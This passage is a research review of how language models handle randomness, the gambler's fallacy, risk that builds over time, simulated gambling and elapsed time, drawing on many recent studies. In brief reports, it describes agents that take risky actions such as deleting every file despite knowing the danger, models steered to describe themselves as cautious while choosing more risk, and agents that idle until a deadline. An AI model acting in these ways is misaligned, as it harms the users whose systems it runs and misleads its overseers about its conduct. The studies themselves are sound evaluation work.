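Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models from 2023 and 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, to flip 20 coins. In eight flips, a fair coin switches sides 3.5 times on average. Most of the models averaged about five switches, even at a high temperature, which makes a model's choices more random. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4 often simply alternated heads and tails. People who invent such sequences also switch too often, about 60% of the time, but five switches out of a possible seven is 71%.

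Van Koevering and Kleinberg also measured next-token probabilities after short histories. The table gives the probability of heads after four heads and after four tails. For a fair coin, both should be 50%. The gambler's fallacy would put the probability below 50% after four heads and above 50% after four tails.

| Model | Heads next, after four heads | Heads next, after four tails |
|---|---|---|
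| GPT-4 | 0.1% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 53% |
| Llama 3 | 74% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 | 74% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 | 27% | 21% |

Only GPT-4 clearly fits that pattern. Gemma 2, a Google model, seems to commit the fallacy after four heads, but it also gives heads a low probability after four tails, so it favours tails in both cases. Llama 3 favours heads in both. Testing only runs of heads would have led to the wrong conclusion about these two models.

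Even GPT-4 seems to follow something closer to a rule of writing the opposite of the last flip than to the gambler's fallacy. Its probability of heads was already 0.1% after a single head, so three more heads made no difference. But among the judges, loan officers and umpires in the previous section, the tendency to reverse grew stronger as the streak got longer.

Llama 3's switching rate also depended on formatting. It fell from 65% to 38%, below a fair coin's 50%, when the prompt asked for letters without spaces. If the switching came from a belief about coins, removing the spaces should not have changed it. Copying from the training data doesn't explain the switching either. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found almost no coin-flip sequences in large samples of web text. The strings of H and T they did find came mostly from computer code, and in those strings an H was usually followed by another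 H. They think the models have learned a more general idea of what a random sequence looks like, but they have not established where that idea comes from.

### An earlier roll changes the prediction

Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, compared models' stated answers with their next-token probabilities on the same problems. Their study now covers ten open-weight models, the newest from 2025. One prompt describes a fair six-sided die, reports the result of a first roll, and stops just before the result of the second. Llama 3.3 70B gave the six numbers almost equal probabilities when the prompt left out the first roll, but clearly uneven ones when the prompt included it. The other models showed similar patterns.

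The models gave the number rolled earlier a lower probability in some cases, which looks like the gambler's fallacy, and a higher one in others, which is closer to a belief in the hot hand. This mixed pattern suggests that an irrelevant roll disturbs the models' predictions, rather than that the models treat a number as due.

The same gap appeared with coin flips. Most models did well on multiple-choice questions about a set of flips, whether or not the problem mentioned an earlier set. When they had to complete a sentence stating the outcome, they usually favoured the most likely result if the problem mentioned no earlier set, but did much worse if it mentioned one.

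Mondal and colleagues give a medical example in which the gap is especially wide. Sam works at a hospital where 18% of the staff work on a surgical ward, and may or may not be one of them. Burnout affects 8% of surgical staff and 16% of the others, while anxiety affects 13% and 10%. Averaged over all staff, the rates are 14.6% for burnout and 10.5% for anxiety, so Sam is more likely to have burnout. On a multiple-choice question about Sam's chance of anxiety, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct option, 11%, a probability of 99.96%. But when asked to complete a sentence about the condition Sam most likely had, it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%.

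This test is somewhat harsh because the sentence forces the model to name a diagnosis before it has done any arithmetic. But in the explanation that followed, the model calculated both averages correctly and still concluded that anxiety was the more likely condition. An agent that calculates before answering would avoid the first problem, but it might still draw the wrong conclusion from correct averages. Agents also write many sentences without calculating anything first, such as a line in a plan about how long a server will stay up.

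### Correct answers to the coin question

Models' stated answers have improved a great deal. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 sixteen questions from psychology, 100 times each. In the gambler's fallacy question, the model imagines tossing an unbiased coin 150 times, with the last toss landing heads, and must give the probability of tails on the next toss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, the largest recent models in the study, answered correctly every time.

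The question is unlikely to mislead a model, because it involves one head rather than a run of them, and stating that the coin is unbiased nearly gives away the answer. Consistent answers to questions that rest on the same idea would be a better sign of understanding, and two of the four models did badly on that measure.

Tversky and Kahneman traced the gambler's fallacy to a belief that small samples resemble large ones. Bini and colleagues tested language models for that belief by asking which of two post offices would have more days when the men registering averaged six feet or taller, one that registers 25 men a day or one that registers 100. The answer is the smaller office, because small samples vary more. Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 could both state that earlier coin flips don't affect later ones, but each failed a question about sample size. Llama 3 70B got the post office question wrong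 all 100 times. GPT-4 got it right, but on another question it always preferred nine draws from a small urn to fifteen from a large one as a guide to the majority colour.

On the ten questions about beliefs combined, the newer generation of models was about 41 percentage points more likely than the older one to give a rational answer, and large models were about 24 points more likely than small ones of the same generation. This makes it risky to apply any result from 2023 or 2024 to the models people use now.

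*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the gambler's fallacy in its list of biases, under errors about randomness. However, the data set it uses for that family measures other things, such as whether a model's choice between two answers depends on their order. Its scores therefore don't measure how often models commit the gambler's fallacy.

Another part of the benchmark is somewhat relevant to hazards. One question asks how likely a company's new diagnostic equipment is to fail, after mentioning that a different company's tool failed recently. The model picks a figure from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and the benchmark compares its answers with and without such information. A shift of more than ten points counts as bias. Across all the judgement questions, the average shift was between 2.7 and 7.7 points for the three models tested: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B.

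It seems wrong to treat every large shift as an error on this question, because a failure of similar equipment is some evidence of how often such equipment fails. How far the estimate should move depends on the information the model already had about the failure rate, which the question doesn't include. A model that ignores all earlier failures would score perfectly, but it would never improve its estimate of an unknown rate.

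### When the memorised answer is wrong

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, found that recent models no longer make the usual errors on classic psychological tests. They suspected that the models recognise the questions, so they assembled 20 problems that each have a tempting wrong answer, rewording the well-known ones, and added 50 ordinary exercises from a university textbook. They tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on each problem four times, both with and without written reasoning.

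The models averaged 96% accuracy on the textbook exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive problems, where ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best at 84%. On famous paradoxes, they were almost perfect with the original wording, but their scores fell by more than 20% when a different story hid the same mathematics. This drop may understate the effect of memory, because some of the stronger models recognised the original problem anyway. Avena and colleagues don't report a separate score for the gambler's fallacy, and results on 20 problems chosen to mislead don't measure how often models go wrong in ordinary use. Newer models may do better.

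One of the reworded problems shows how a memorised answer can do harm. In the original Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. In the altered version, the losing doors hide sheep instead of goats, and the contestant wants one particular sheep because its billionaire owner will pay well for its return. The host can't tell the two sheep apart. He opens a door at random from the unchosen doors that hide sheep, and reveals the ordinary one.

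In this version, the contestant should stay. If the first choice was the valuable sheep, the host had to reveal the ordinary one, since the only other door hid the car. If the first choice was the car, he would have revealed the ordinary sheep only half the time. The first choice can't have been the ordinary sheep, because the host revealed it behind another door. Staying therefore wins the valuable sheep two times out of three. Several models answered "switch", which is correct only for the famous version.

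A model could make the same mistake with hazards by applying the lesson about coins everywhere. Suppose an electrician tests fuses picked at random from a box of six, one of them faulty, and the first three tests find good fuses. The chance that the next fuse is faulty is 1/6 if the electrician puts each fuse back after testing it, but 1/3 if the electrician sets the tested fuses aside. A model that has memorised "past outcomes do not matter" will answer 1/6 in both cases.

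None of these five studies scores models on whether they get both halves of such a pair right. Mondal and colleagues have "independent" and "dependent" versions of their dice problems, but in the dependent version the model only has to add the first roll to the second. The first roll doesn't change the probabilities for the second.

Another of their variants comes closer, although they don't present it as a problem about waiting. The prompt gives a clue about a die roll, such as that the result is greater than 3. If the number rolled were the day a part fails, this clue would mean that the part had survived three days. Its chance of failing on day four would then be 1/3, up from 1/6 at the start, so the hazard would have risen. When the clue left only one possible result, every model favoured it. When several results remained, the models could usually state the correct probability, but their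 next-token probabilities often favoured an unlikely result.

The forecasting task that Bini and colleagues used also varies how much the past matters. A model sees a graph of 40 values and predicts the next ones. Each value follows the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where μ is a constant, εₜ is random noise, and ρ sets how strongly each value depends on the one before. When ρ is 0 the previous value is irrelevant, and when ρ is close to 1 most of it carries over. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts that implied roughly the right ρ across a wide range of values. The smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash behaved as if the past mattered more than it did.

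This is better evidence than the coin question, because no single rule about the past can succeed at every value of ρ. The task still differs from judging a hazard, because the model predicts the size of the next value rather than whether an event will happen. The model also has 40 observations to work from, whereas someone judging the risk from a server that has never failed has no past failures to use as data.

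The three machines from the first section would make a more direct test, because a model that ignores the past gets only machine A right. The test would need new wording and varied numbers, or it would soon be as familiar as the Monty Hall problem.

### Risk over a period and forecasts with deadlines

None of the five studies reports a separate score for cumulative risk. A score of 96% on textbook exercises suggests that recent models could usually calculate the chance of at least one failure in a year when asked. But a planner scheduling a year of unattended running has to notice that the calculation is needed, whereas an exam question asks for it directly.

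The studies don't report how well models estimate an unknown failure rate either. To test this fairly, researchers would have to state how much is known at the start, because that determines how far days without a failure should lower the estimate, as with machine C. Without that information, a wide range of answers is defensible.

Forecasts with several deadlines offer a further way to test a model's idea of a hazard, again one that these studies leave out. Suppose that on 1 January an AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that an event will happen by the end of March, 35% by the end of June and 40% by the end of December. To find the chance of the event in each period, given that it has not happened before, divide the increase in the forecast by the probability that was left:

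(F₂ − F₁) / (1 − F₁)

F₁ and F₂ are the forecasts for the earlier and later deadlines. Spreading each result evenly over its period gives a monthly hazard.

| Deadline | Forecast | Chance in this period, if it has not happened before | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March | 20% | 20% | 7.4% |
| End of June | 35% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| End of December | 40% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

These forecasts are possible, but they imply that after June the hazard drops to about a fifth of its earlier level. That would make sense if, for example, a parliament were likely to vote before its summer break. Without such a reason, the drop suggests that the forecaster chose three plausible-looking numbers without thinking about the months in between.

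Checking that later deadlines have higher probabilities catches some errors, including ones some people made in Doyle's experiments, but any set of forecasts that passes will fit some hazard, however odd. For a stricter test, a researcher could also ask for the chance of the event by the end of December if it has not happened by the end of June. The answer that fits the other forecasts is 7.7%. If the model's answer is 20%, the researcher can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong without knowing the true hazard.

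Researchers could also repeat the question as time passes. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of an event within a year and knows the hazard is constant, the chance by the same deadline should fall to 16% after six months without the event. A forecaster who still says 30% has doubled the hazard for the remaining months, perhaps unintentionally. But if the question is always about the twelve months after it is asked, 30% is still correct.

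## Language models tested with repeated gambles

A bet depends on a player's goals and taste for risk as well as beliefs about the odds, so it is less clear evidence of those beliefs than a direct answer. But repeated gambles resemble an agent's work more than exam questions do, because the model chooses, sees the result and chooses again, without being asked to calculate anything.

### A slot machine with constant odds

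In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. It pays three times the bet in 30% of rounds and nothing in the others, so a dollar bet returns 90 cents on average. The chance of winning is the same in every round, so the hazard is constant if a win is treated as the event. A player who wants the highest expected balance should not bet at all.

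Every bet was $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model could bet any whole number of dollars from $5 to $100. The prompt listed earlier rounds and highlighted losing streaks. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money. The latest version of the study (2026) covers 1,600 games per model under each betting rule, spread over 32 combinations of extra instructions.

| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Mean rounds, fixed bets | Mean rounds, free bets |
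|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

Bet size alone explains part of this gap. A player who bets $10 at a time can't lose $100 in fewer than ten rounds, and on average the models stopped before then. A single $100 bet loses everything 70% of the time.

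To allow for this, Lee and colleagues also ran games in which the fixed bet equaled the maximum free bet, which they set at four levels from $10 to $70. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was still 7 to 45 percentage points higher with free betting at every level. But those games used all five extra instructions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt under either betting rule, which is evidence against a fixed false belief about how slot machines work.

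### Did the models think a win was due?

A player who commits the gambler's fallacy should bet more after losses and less after wins. When the models could choose how much to bet, their bets as a share of their balance rose by an average of 58% after one loss and 28% after one win.

Both figures count every fall as zero, so even bets that moved up and down at random would show a rise. The share of the balance being bet also grows after a loss if the bet stays the same, since $20 is 20% of $100 but 25% of the remaining $80. After a win, the same bet is a smaller share of the balance, so the 28% must include bets that grew in dollars. A belief in the hot hand could explain those increases, as could a greater willingness to risk money the model has just won, but a belief that a win is due after losses doesn't.

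Lee and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for telltale phrases. One list, drawn from Llama's replies, includes "due for", "overdue", "bound to win", and "more likely" closely followed by "win". Another list, based on research into human gamblers, has a gambler's fallacy category that covers both wins that are due and hot and cold streaks. But a player who expects a cold streak to continue believes the opposite of one who thinks a win is due. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrote that three losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak".

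The published results compare conditions but don't give the share of replies containing each kind of phrase, so they don't show how often replies described a win as due. Phrases about patterns, including machines that are "due", were more common with free bets in four models, by 0.8 to 7.9 percentage points, and less common in Gemini and Llama. Phrases about changed odds also rose in some models and fell in others. The results were clearer for talk of winning back losses. After a loss, such talk was more common with free bets in five of the six models, by 4.8 to 17.7 points.

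No human readers checked the keyword rules, which would count "I'm not due for a win" as a sign of the gambler's fallacy. One of the study's examples of loss recovery is a reply in which GPT-4.1-mini mentions the temptation to raise the bet after three losses, then warns that this could use up the money.

An earlier version of the study, with four models, concluded that all of them reproduced the gambler's fallacy. The latest version reports only that language expressing the fallacy appears in the same conditions as risky betting, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

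### Goals, lost money and imitation

Goals are a strong rival explanation. In a second game, the models chose among three losing gambles and a safe exit. Asking them to set their own target raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while an instruction to maximise rewards had almost no effect. The targets didn't work well as stopping points. The models raised their target during play in 25% to 37% of the games with the goal instruction, counting only goals they stated outright.

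A target can justify large bets even when the player knows the odds perfectly. Suppose a player on the slot machine must turn $100 into $200. Always betting $5 succeeds about 11% of the time, because the machine's 10% edge reduces the balance over hundreds of rounds. Betting just enough to reach $200 with one win, or the whole balance if it is too small for that, succeeds about 45% of the time. Adopting this target is still a bad idea, but the large bets don't show that the player misunderstands the odds.

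For loss chasing, the most useful experiment changes one rule at a time for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Mean bet | Bet again after first loss | Mean rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $70 | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

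Bankruptcy is much more common when the model can choose its bet again after each round, even though its average bet is then smaller. Lee and colleagues conclude that free betting leads to more bankruptcies because it lets the model chase losses. That seems plausible, but the results would be much the same if the model simply kept playing for as long as it could afford another bet. Neither explanation requires the model to believe that a win is due.

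Gemini's results are also hard to explain by the gambler's fallacy or loss chasing. In 320 of its 769 bankrupt games with free bets, it lost everything on a single large first bet, so it had no earlier losses to misread or win back.

The models might also be imitating gamblers. Lee and colleagues tested a narrow form of this idea by putting a sample game in the prompt, with either cautious or escalating bets. They tested three models through their makers' services, each with fixed bets and with bets whose size the model chose. Only Gemini clearly changed, and only when it chose its bet sizes. It went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. An arithmetic error in the examples may have made escalation look more profitable. Llama and Gemma barely responded to the examples.

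This shows that the models rarely copied a gambler in the prompt. It doesn't rule out that they learned gambling habits from stories in their training data, especially since the main prompt tells the model that it is at a casino. The second game is described as an investment and still produced many bankruptcies, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A better test would keep the odds but change the story completely, for instance to an agent that pays for each attempt to restart a failed job.

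Some prompts did not tell the models the odds. A gambler who doesn't know the odds, and starts out thinking every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, should lower their estimate from 50% to 17% after four straight losses, which makes betting more an even worse response. Models went bankrupt slightly less often when prompts stated both the 30% chance of winning and the threefold payout than under other prompts with the same number of extra instructions. The rates were 20% against 26% with two instructions and 42% against 47% with four.

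A blunter instruction, which said that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best, worked better. When the models could choose bets of up to $70, it cut the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% for Llama, from 32% to 2% for Gemini and from 15% to zero for Gemma. But the instruction includes the correct answer, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had misjudged the odds without it.

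The models' goals and readiness to keep playing explain the results better than the gambler's fallacy does. The fallacy may still contribute, and asking the models for their chance of winning before each bet would be an easy way to test this.

### A machine on which wins do become due

In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play three slot machines that each paid double the bet. Two had constant chances of winning, 50% and 35%. On the third, called Streak, the chance started at 40% and rose by five percentage points with each consecutive loss, up to 80%. The model received the same instructions for all three machines and no information about how they worked.

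This compares constant and rising hazards using the same model and prompts, though the event is a win rather than a harm. On Streak, the gambler's fallacy is correct because a win does become more likely after a run of losses. On average, a dollar bet loses 20 cents when the chance of winning is 40%, breaks even after two losses in a row, and gains 20 cents after four. A player who knew the rule would bet as little as possible after a win and more after several losses.

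The model also played as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50, for up to 50 rounds per session. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average and the poor one 37.4, so the character affected how long the model played far more than the machines' behavior did. This is not very surprising, because the prompt told the rich character to preserve wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks.

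In each round, GPT-4.1 rated the risk from 0 to 100. For the poor character, the correlation between round number and rating was 0.032, where 0 means no trend and 1 means a steady rise. The rating settled near 65 within about five rounds. Dubedy takes this as evidence that the model hardly updates its beliefs from feedback.

A flat trend in the ratings is weaker evidence against learning than it seems, because a player who learns should lower the rating of a good machine and raise that of a bad one, and these changes can cancel out when an analysis combines the machines. If a machine stays constant, the player's estimate should also level off eventually. The middle-income character's ratings did rise over the first few rounds, with a correlation of 0.32.

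The model also rated how fair each machine seemed, again from 0 to 100. The averages were 60.0 for the 50% machine, 54.3 for the 35% machine and 55.5 for Streak. Dubedy considers this poor discrimination, but even a careful observer would often be unsure which machine it was after 37 rounds. In that many rounds, the 50% machine gives about 18 or 19 wins and the 35% machine about 13, and either number can easily be off by three.

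Streak would be even harder to recognise. If a win resets the chance of winning to 40%, only about ten of 37 rounds would come after two or more losses in a row, too few to reveal a rising chance. The machine would pay out in about 45% of rounds overall, which is between the rates for the other two machines. The model's average rating for Streak was also between its ratings for the other two, so the model may have responded to the share of wins without noticing their order.

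The betting gives no sign that the model noticed either. The poor character's bets stayed about the same after wins and losses. The middle-income character bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses. This is the opposite of what makes sense on Streak, although these averages appear to combine bets from different machines.

A fairer test would state each machine's rule and ask for the chance of winning the next round. After four losses, the answers should be 50%, 35% and 60%. The fairness rating can't replace that question, because a machine can have good or bad odds overall whether the chance of winning rises, falls or stays the same from round to round.

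### Balloons and cards

Psychologists use two well-known gambling tasks in which the hazard rises. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds a little money, which the player can collect at any time. If the balloon bursts first, the player loses that money. In a common version for people, the balloon is equally likely to burst at any of 128 pumps, so after k safe pumps, the next one has a 1/(128 − k) chance of bursting it.

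In the Columbia Card Task, the player turns over cards from a set of 32, some of which are loss cards. Each safe card earns points, and a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. After k safe cards, the chance that the next card is a loss card is L/(32 − k), where L is the number of loss cards in the set.

| Safe steps so far | Next pump bursts the balloon | Next card is a loss, with one loss card | Next card is a loss, with three loss cards |
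|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 25% |
| 28 | 1.0% | 25% | 75% |

The chance that the balloon bursts on the next pump rises slowly at first and is only 1.6% after 64 safe pumps. Yet 64 is the best place to stop, because the next pump would risk the money earned from all 64 to gain one more pump's worth.

That growing stake makes the balloon task a poor test of whether a player understands a rising hazard. Suppose the chance of bursting stayed at 1% for every pump. After 99 pumps, the next one would offer a 99% chance of gaining one unit and a 1% chance of losing 99, so the player should stop even though the hazard had never changed. A player who stops may have noticed the rising hazard, the larger stake, or neither. The fishing game described earlier is better in this respect because it has versions with different hazards.

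Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) included the balloon task in *CogBench*, a set of seven psychological experiments that they ran on 35 models. They found that open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones. Those models are now old. Even with newer models, a count of pumps can't distinguish a model that responds to danger from one that tends to stop after ten pumps whatever happens.

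*Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) used both tasks to test four open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models had to choose the number of cards or pumps in advance. They saw no results along the way, so they could not stop partway in response to rising risk.

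Naming a good number in advance requires some grasp of cumulative risk. With three loss cards, the chance of turning over 10 cards safely is 31%, and for 16 cards it is 11%. But the researchers studied how interventions inside the models changed the number, not whether the number suited the odds. In the balloon task, they told the model only that the balloon would burst at an unknown point, so it couldn't have worked out how the risk of bursting changed as the balloon grew.

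Kocielnik and colleagues used steering, adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its answers in some direction. They built some patterns from the difference between a model's bold and cautious choices. A pattern taken from one task strongly changed choices in that task but kept only 7% of its usual effect in the other. If the models' card and pump choices had both depended on one general estimate of danger, the effect should have carried over better.

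Other patterns came from instructions to take or avoid risks in a task. These lost about two-thirds of their effect on choices when the researchers removed components linked to superficial cues, mainly about large and small quantities. The instructions seem to have worked largely by making the models favour bigger or smaller numbers. This doesn't show how the models choose without steering, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model that pumps many times has judged the balloon to be safe.

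The measurement for the balloon task was also awkward, because the models rarely began their reply with a bare number. The valid answers therefore received only about 4% of the probability, compared with 98% in the card task.

### Learning about rare events from feedback

In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), Horowitz and Plonsky gave models repeated choices in which they had to learn the odds from the results, and compared them with people. On average, both models and people gave rare events too little weight. The models also relied heavily on the most recent results, whereas people reacted to them in more complicated ways.

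Relying on recent results is enough to make rare events seem less likely than they are. Suppose an option causes a large loss in 5% of rounds. A player who looks only at the last ten rounds will see no loss 60% of the time and will then treat the option as safe. Right after a loss, the player will estimate the risk at 10% or more. If the rate is constant, old and new rounds are equally informative, so the player should count them all, as in the calculation for machine C.

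People in such experiments often change their choice after any surprising result, good or bad. Their wariness of a rare event also tends to rise and fall over the rounds that follow it. Horowitz and Plonsky found neither pattern in the models. A model can therefore match people's average caution but learn differently, and it may behave quite unlike them just after an accident or during a long period without one.

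An agent that relied heavily on recent results would do the most harm when failures are rare and severe, because it would not be careful enough during periods without failures. The same habit could help if the hazard were changing, because older results would then be less informative about the current hazard.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

A correct risk estimate is useful only if the agent acts on it. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) compares what models know about dangerous actions with what they do as agents. The models answered correctly more than 98% of the time when asked directly whether an action, such as deleting every file on a computer, was dangerous. Their scores fell by more than 23% when they had to spot the same risks in a record of an agent's work. When they acted as the agent, they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time.

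A single action can cause these dangers, whereas cumulative hazards build up over time, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would mishandle a constant or rising hazard. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model that answers the coin and post office questions well would plan sensibly for a year of running unattended. The gap was also present in more capable models and in models trained to reason at length. A separate checker that reviewed the agent's proposed actions in more general terms reduced risky actions by up to 55%, which suggests that the models often had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it at the right moment.

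Kocielnik and colleagues found a related split between questionnaire answers and choices inside their four models. Steering patterns built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons but their card and balloon choices in none of 40. By combining patterns, the researchers could also make a model describe itself as more cautious while choosing more risk, or the reverse. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

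In Dubedy's study, GPT-4.1's statements matched its actions better in some respects. On average, it predicted a loss in the rounds where it stopped and a small gain in the rounds where it played. As the poor character, it bet less when it rated the risk higher. A prudent player would do the same, though Dubedy regards this as an inconsistency.

However, the model gave its ratings and its decision in the same reply, so it may have written one to fit the other. A cleaner test would be to ask one copy of the model for the chance of a loss and have another copy, with the same history, choose whether to go on. If the stated chance rose correctly but the choices stayed the same, the model would be estimating the risk correctly but failing to act on it.

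## Whether agents take account of elapsed time

An agent can also misjudge a risk because it doesn't know how long it has been waiting. The length of the wait doesn't affect tomorrow's risk for machine A, but an agent needs to know it to judge the risk for machine B, which wears out, or machine C, whose rate is unknown.

Even for machine A, this assumes the agent knows that the machine is still running. If nobody has looked at it for 100 days, there is a 63.4% chance that it has already failed. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, apply the same arithmetic to facts an agent has looked up. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the agent acts on it is

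exp(−λΔ₁) × exp(−λΔ₂)

where Δ₁ is the time from checking the fact to making the decision, and Δ₂ is the time from the decision to the action. Checking again just before deciding removes the first delay but not the second. In their example, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30, and at 18:40 the grid operator announces a power cut in that district. If such facts changed at a rate of 1% an hour, even a perfectly fresh one would have a 7% chance of being out of date by dinner.

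An agent can go wrong about elapsed time in three ways. It may not know how much time has passed, it may know but ignore it, or it may apply the wrong rule, for example by treating a worn part as no more dangerous than a new one. Only applying the wrong rule can be a mistake about hazards. This mistake can be hard to distinguish from ignoring the time, because an agent that ignores machine B's age gives the same estimate every day, as does one that knows the age but believes the hazard is constant.

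### Text as a rough clock

A language model receives text and does no computation between messages. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a user may type a few words slowly or paste a long passage instantly, so a message's length is a poor guide to how much time passed before it arrived. While the model is writing, the amount of text it has produced is a better guide to elapsed time, provided its speed stays the same. To judge any other interval, it needs a timestamp, a clock tool or an event from which to infer the time.

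Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies and asked which reply had taken longer to write. From the text alone, the models correctly chose the longer reply 67% to 92% of the time. When the researchers added timestamps showing that the longer reply had taken less time, the two smallest models followed the timestamps in only 27% and 48% of cases, while two models trained to reason at length did so in 98% and 99%. So some models could already give explicit times priority over text length in 2025, at least when the question was about time.

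### Estimating how long a task takes

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. The tasks ranged from writing a trivial program to building a text-search engine, and took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Two small open models guessed too low on average, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real times.

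GPT-5 seems to have judged how long tasks would take by how hard they sounded. In 11 pairs where the task labelled harder was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice. Estimates made after the tasks were also poor. GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting 8 seconds had taken 42 seconds, and in a smaller test with tools, it estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

Errors in estimating elapsed time matter more when a hazard rises. If an agent's estimate of the elapsed time is r times the true value, its estimate of a Weibull hazard with shape k will be r^(k−1) times the true value, and its estimate of the cumulative hazard r^k times. Suppose an agent monitoring a part whose hazard has shape 2 mistakes ten minutes for 30 seconds. Its estimate of the current hazard will be a twentieth of the true value, and its estimate of the cumulative hazard a four-hundredth. If the hazard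 were constant, the agent would get the current hazard right and underestimate the cumulative hazard by a factor of 20. In both cases, the agent may understand hazards correctly and be wrong only about how much time has passed.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three much newer models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 222 tasks in coding, research and computer use. Each model forecast how long a task would take, then did the task in a separate run with no time limit. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and the models usually overestimated.

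These errors are smaller than GPT-5's, but differences in task length confound the comparison. GPT-5's tasks finished in seconds, whereas the median task here took 6 to 13 minutes, depending on the model. All three models gave a median forecast of 15 minutes. A model that habitually forecasts minutes will look better calibrated on tasks that take minutes.

The models did much better when they looked back at 23 finished tasks with the full record in view. Sol's estimates were typically within 7% of the true time. Many agents sensibly searched the record for clock readings. Without timestamps and other clues about time, the typical error rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two, with the largest errors on short questions. A tool that reported elapsed time made the estimates almost exact. The newest models can therefore reliably work out how long they have been running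 only if they have timing information.

An agent that has a clock may still not keep to a schedule. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents how long to work, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times as long. In one run, Fable was told to work for 75 seconds but thought for ten minutes before it first checked the clock.

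Changing the software around Fable and Astra affected these results far less than changing the model did. Agents that ended on time had not always worked until then. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept.

These tasks measure how well an agent can work out how much time has passed, which it needs to know to reason about a hazard that accumulates. They can't show whether the agent then reasons about the hazard correctly, because none of them involves an event that might or might not happen.

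### Deciding whether to check again

Deciding whether to repeat a lookup is closer to reasoning about an accumulating hazard, because the chance that information has changed usually grows with its age. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this decision with TicToc, which is built from 76 scenarios in which an assistant has already used a tool and the user later asks a follow-up question. The assistant can answer from the earlier result or call the tool again.

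Each conversation came in three versions that differed only in the delay before the last question. For fast-changing information, such as share prices, the delays averaged three seconds, three minutes and three hours. For slow-changing information, such as an airline's baggage rules, they averaged three minutes, three days and three months. At least five people judged each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions for which people clearly preferred one action.

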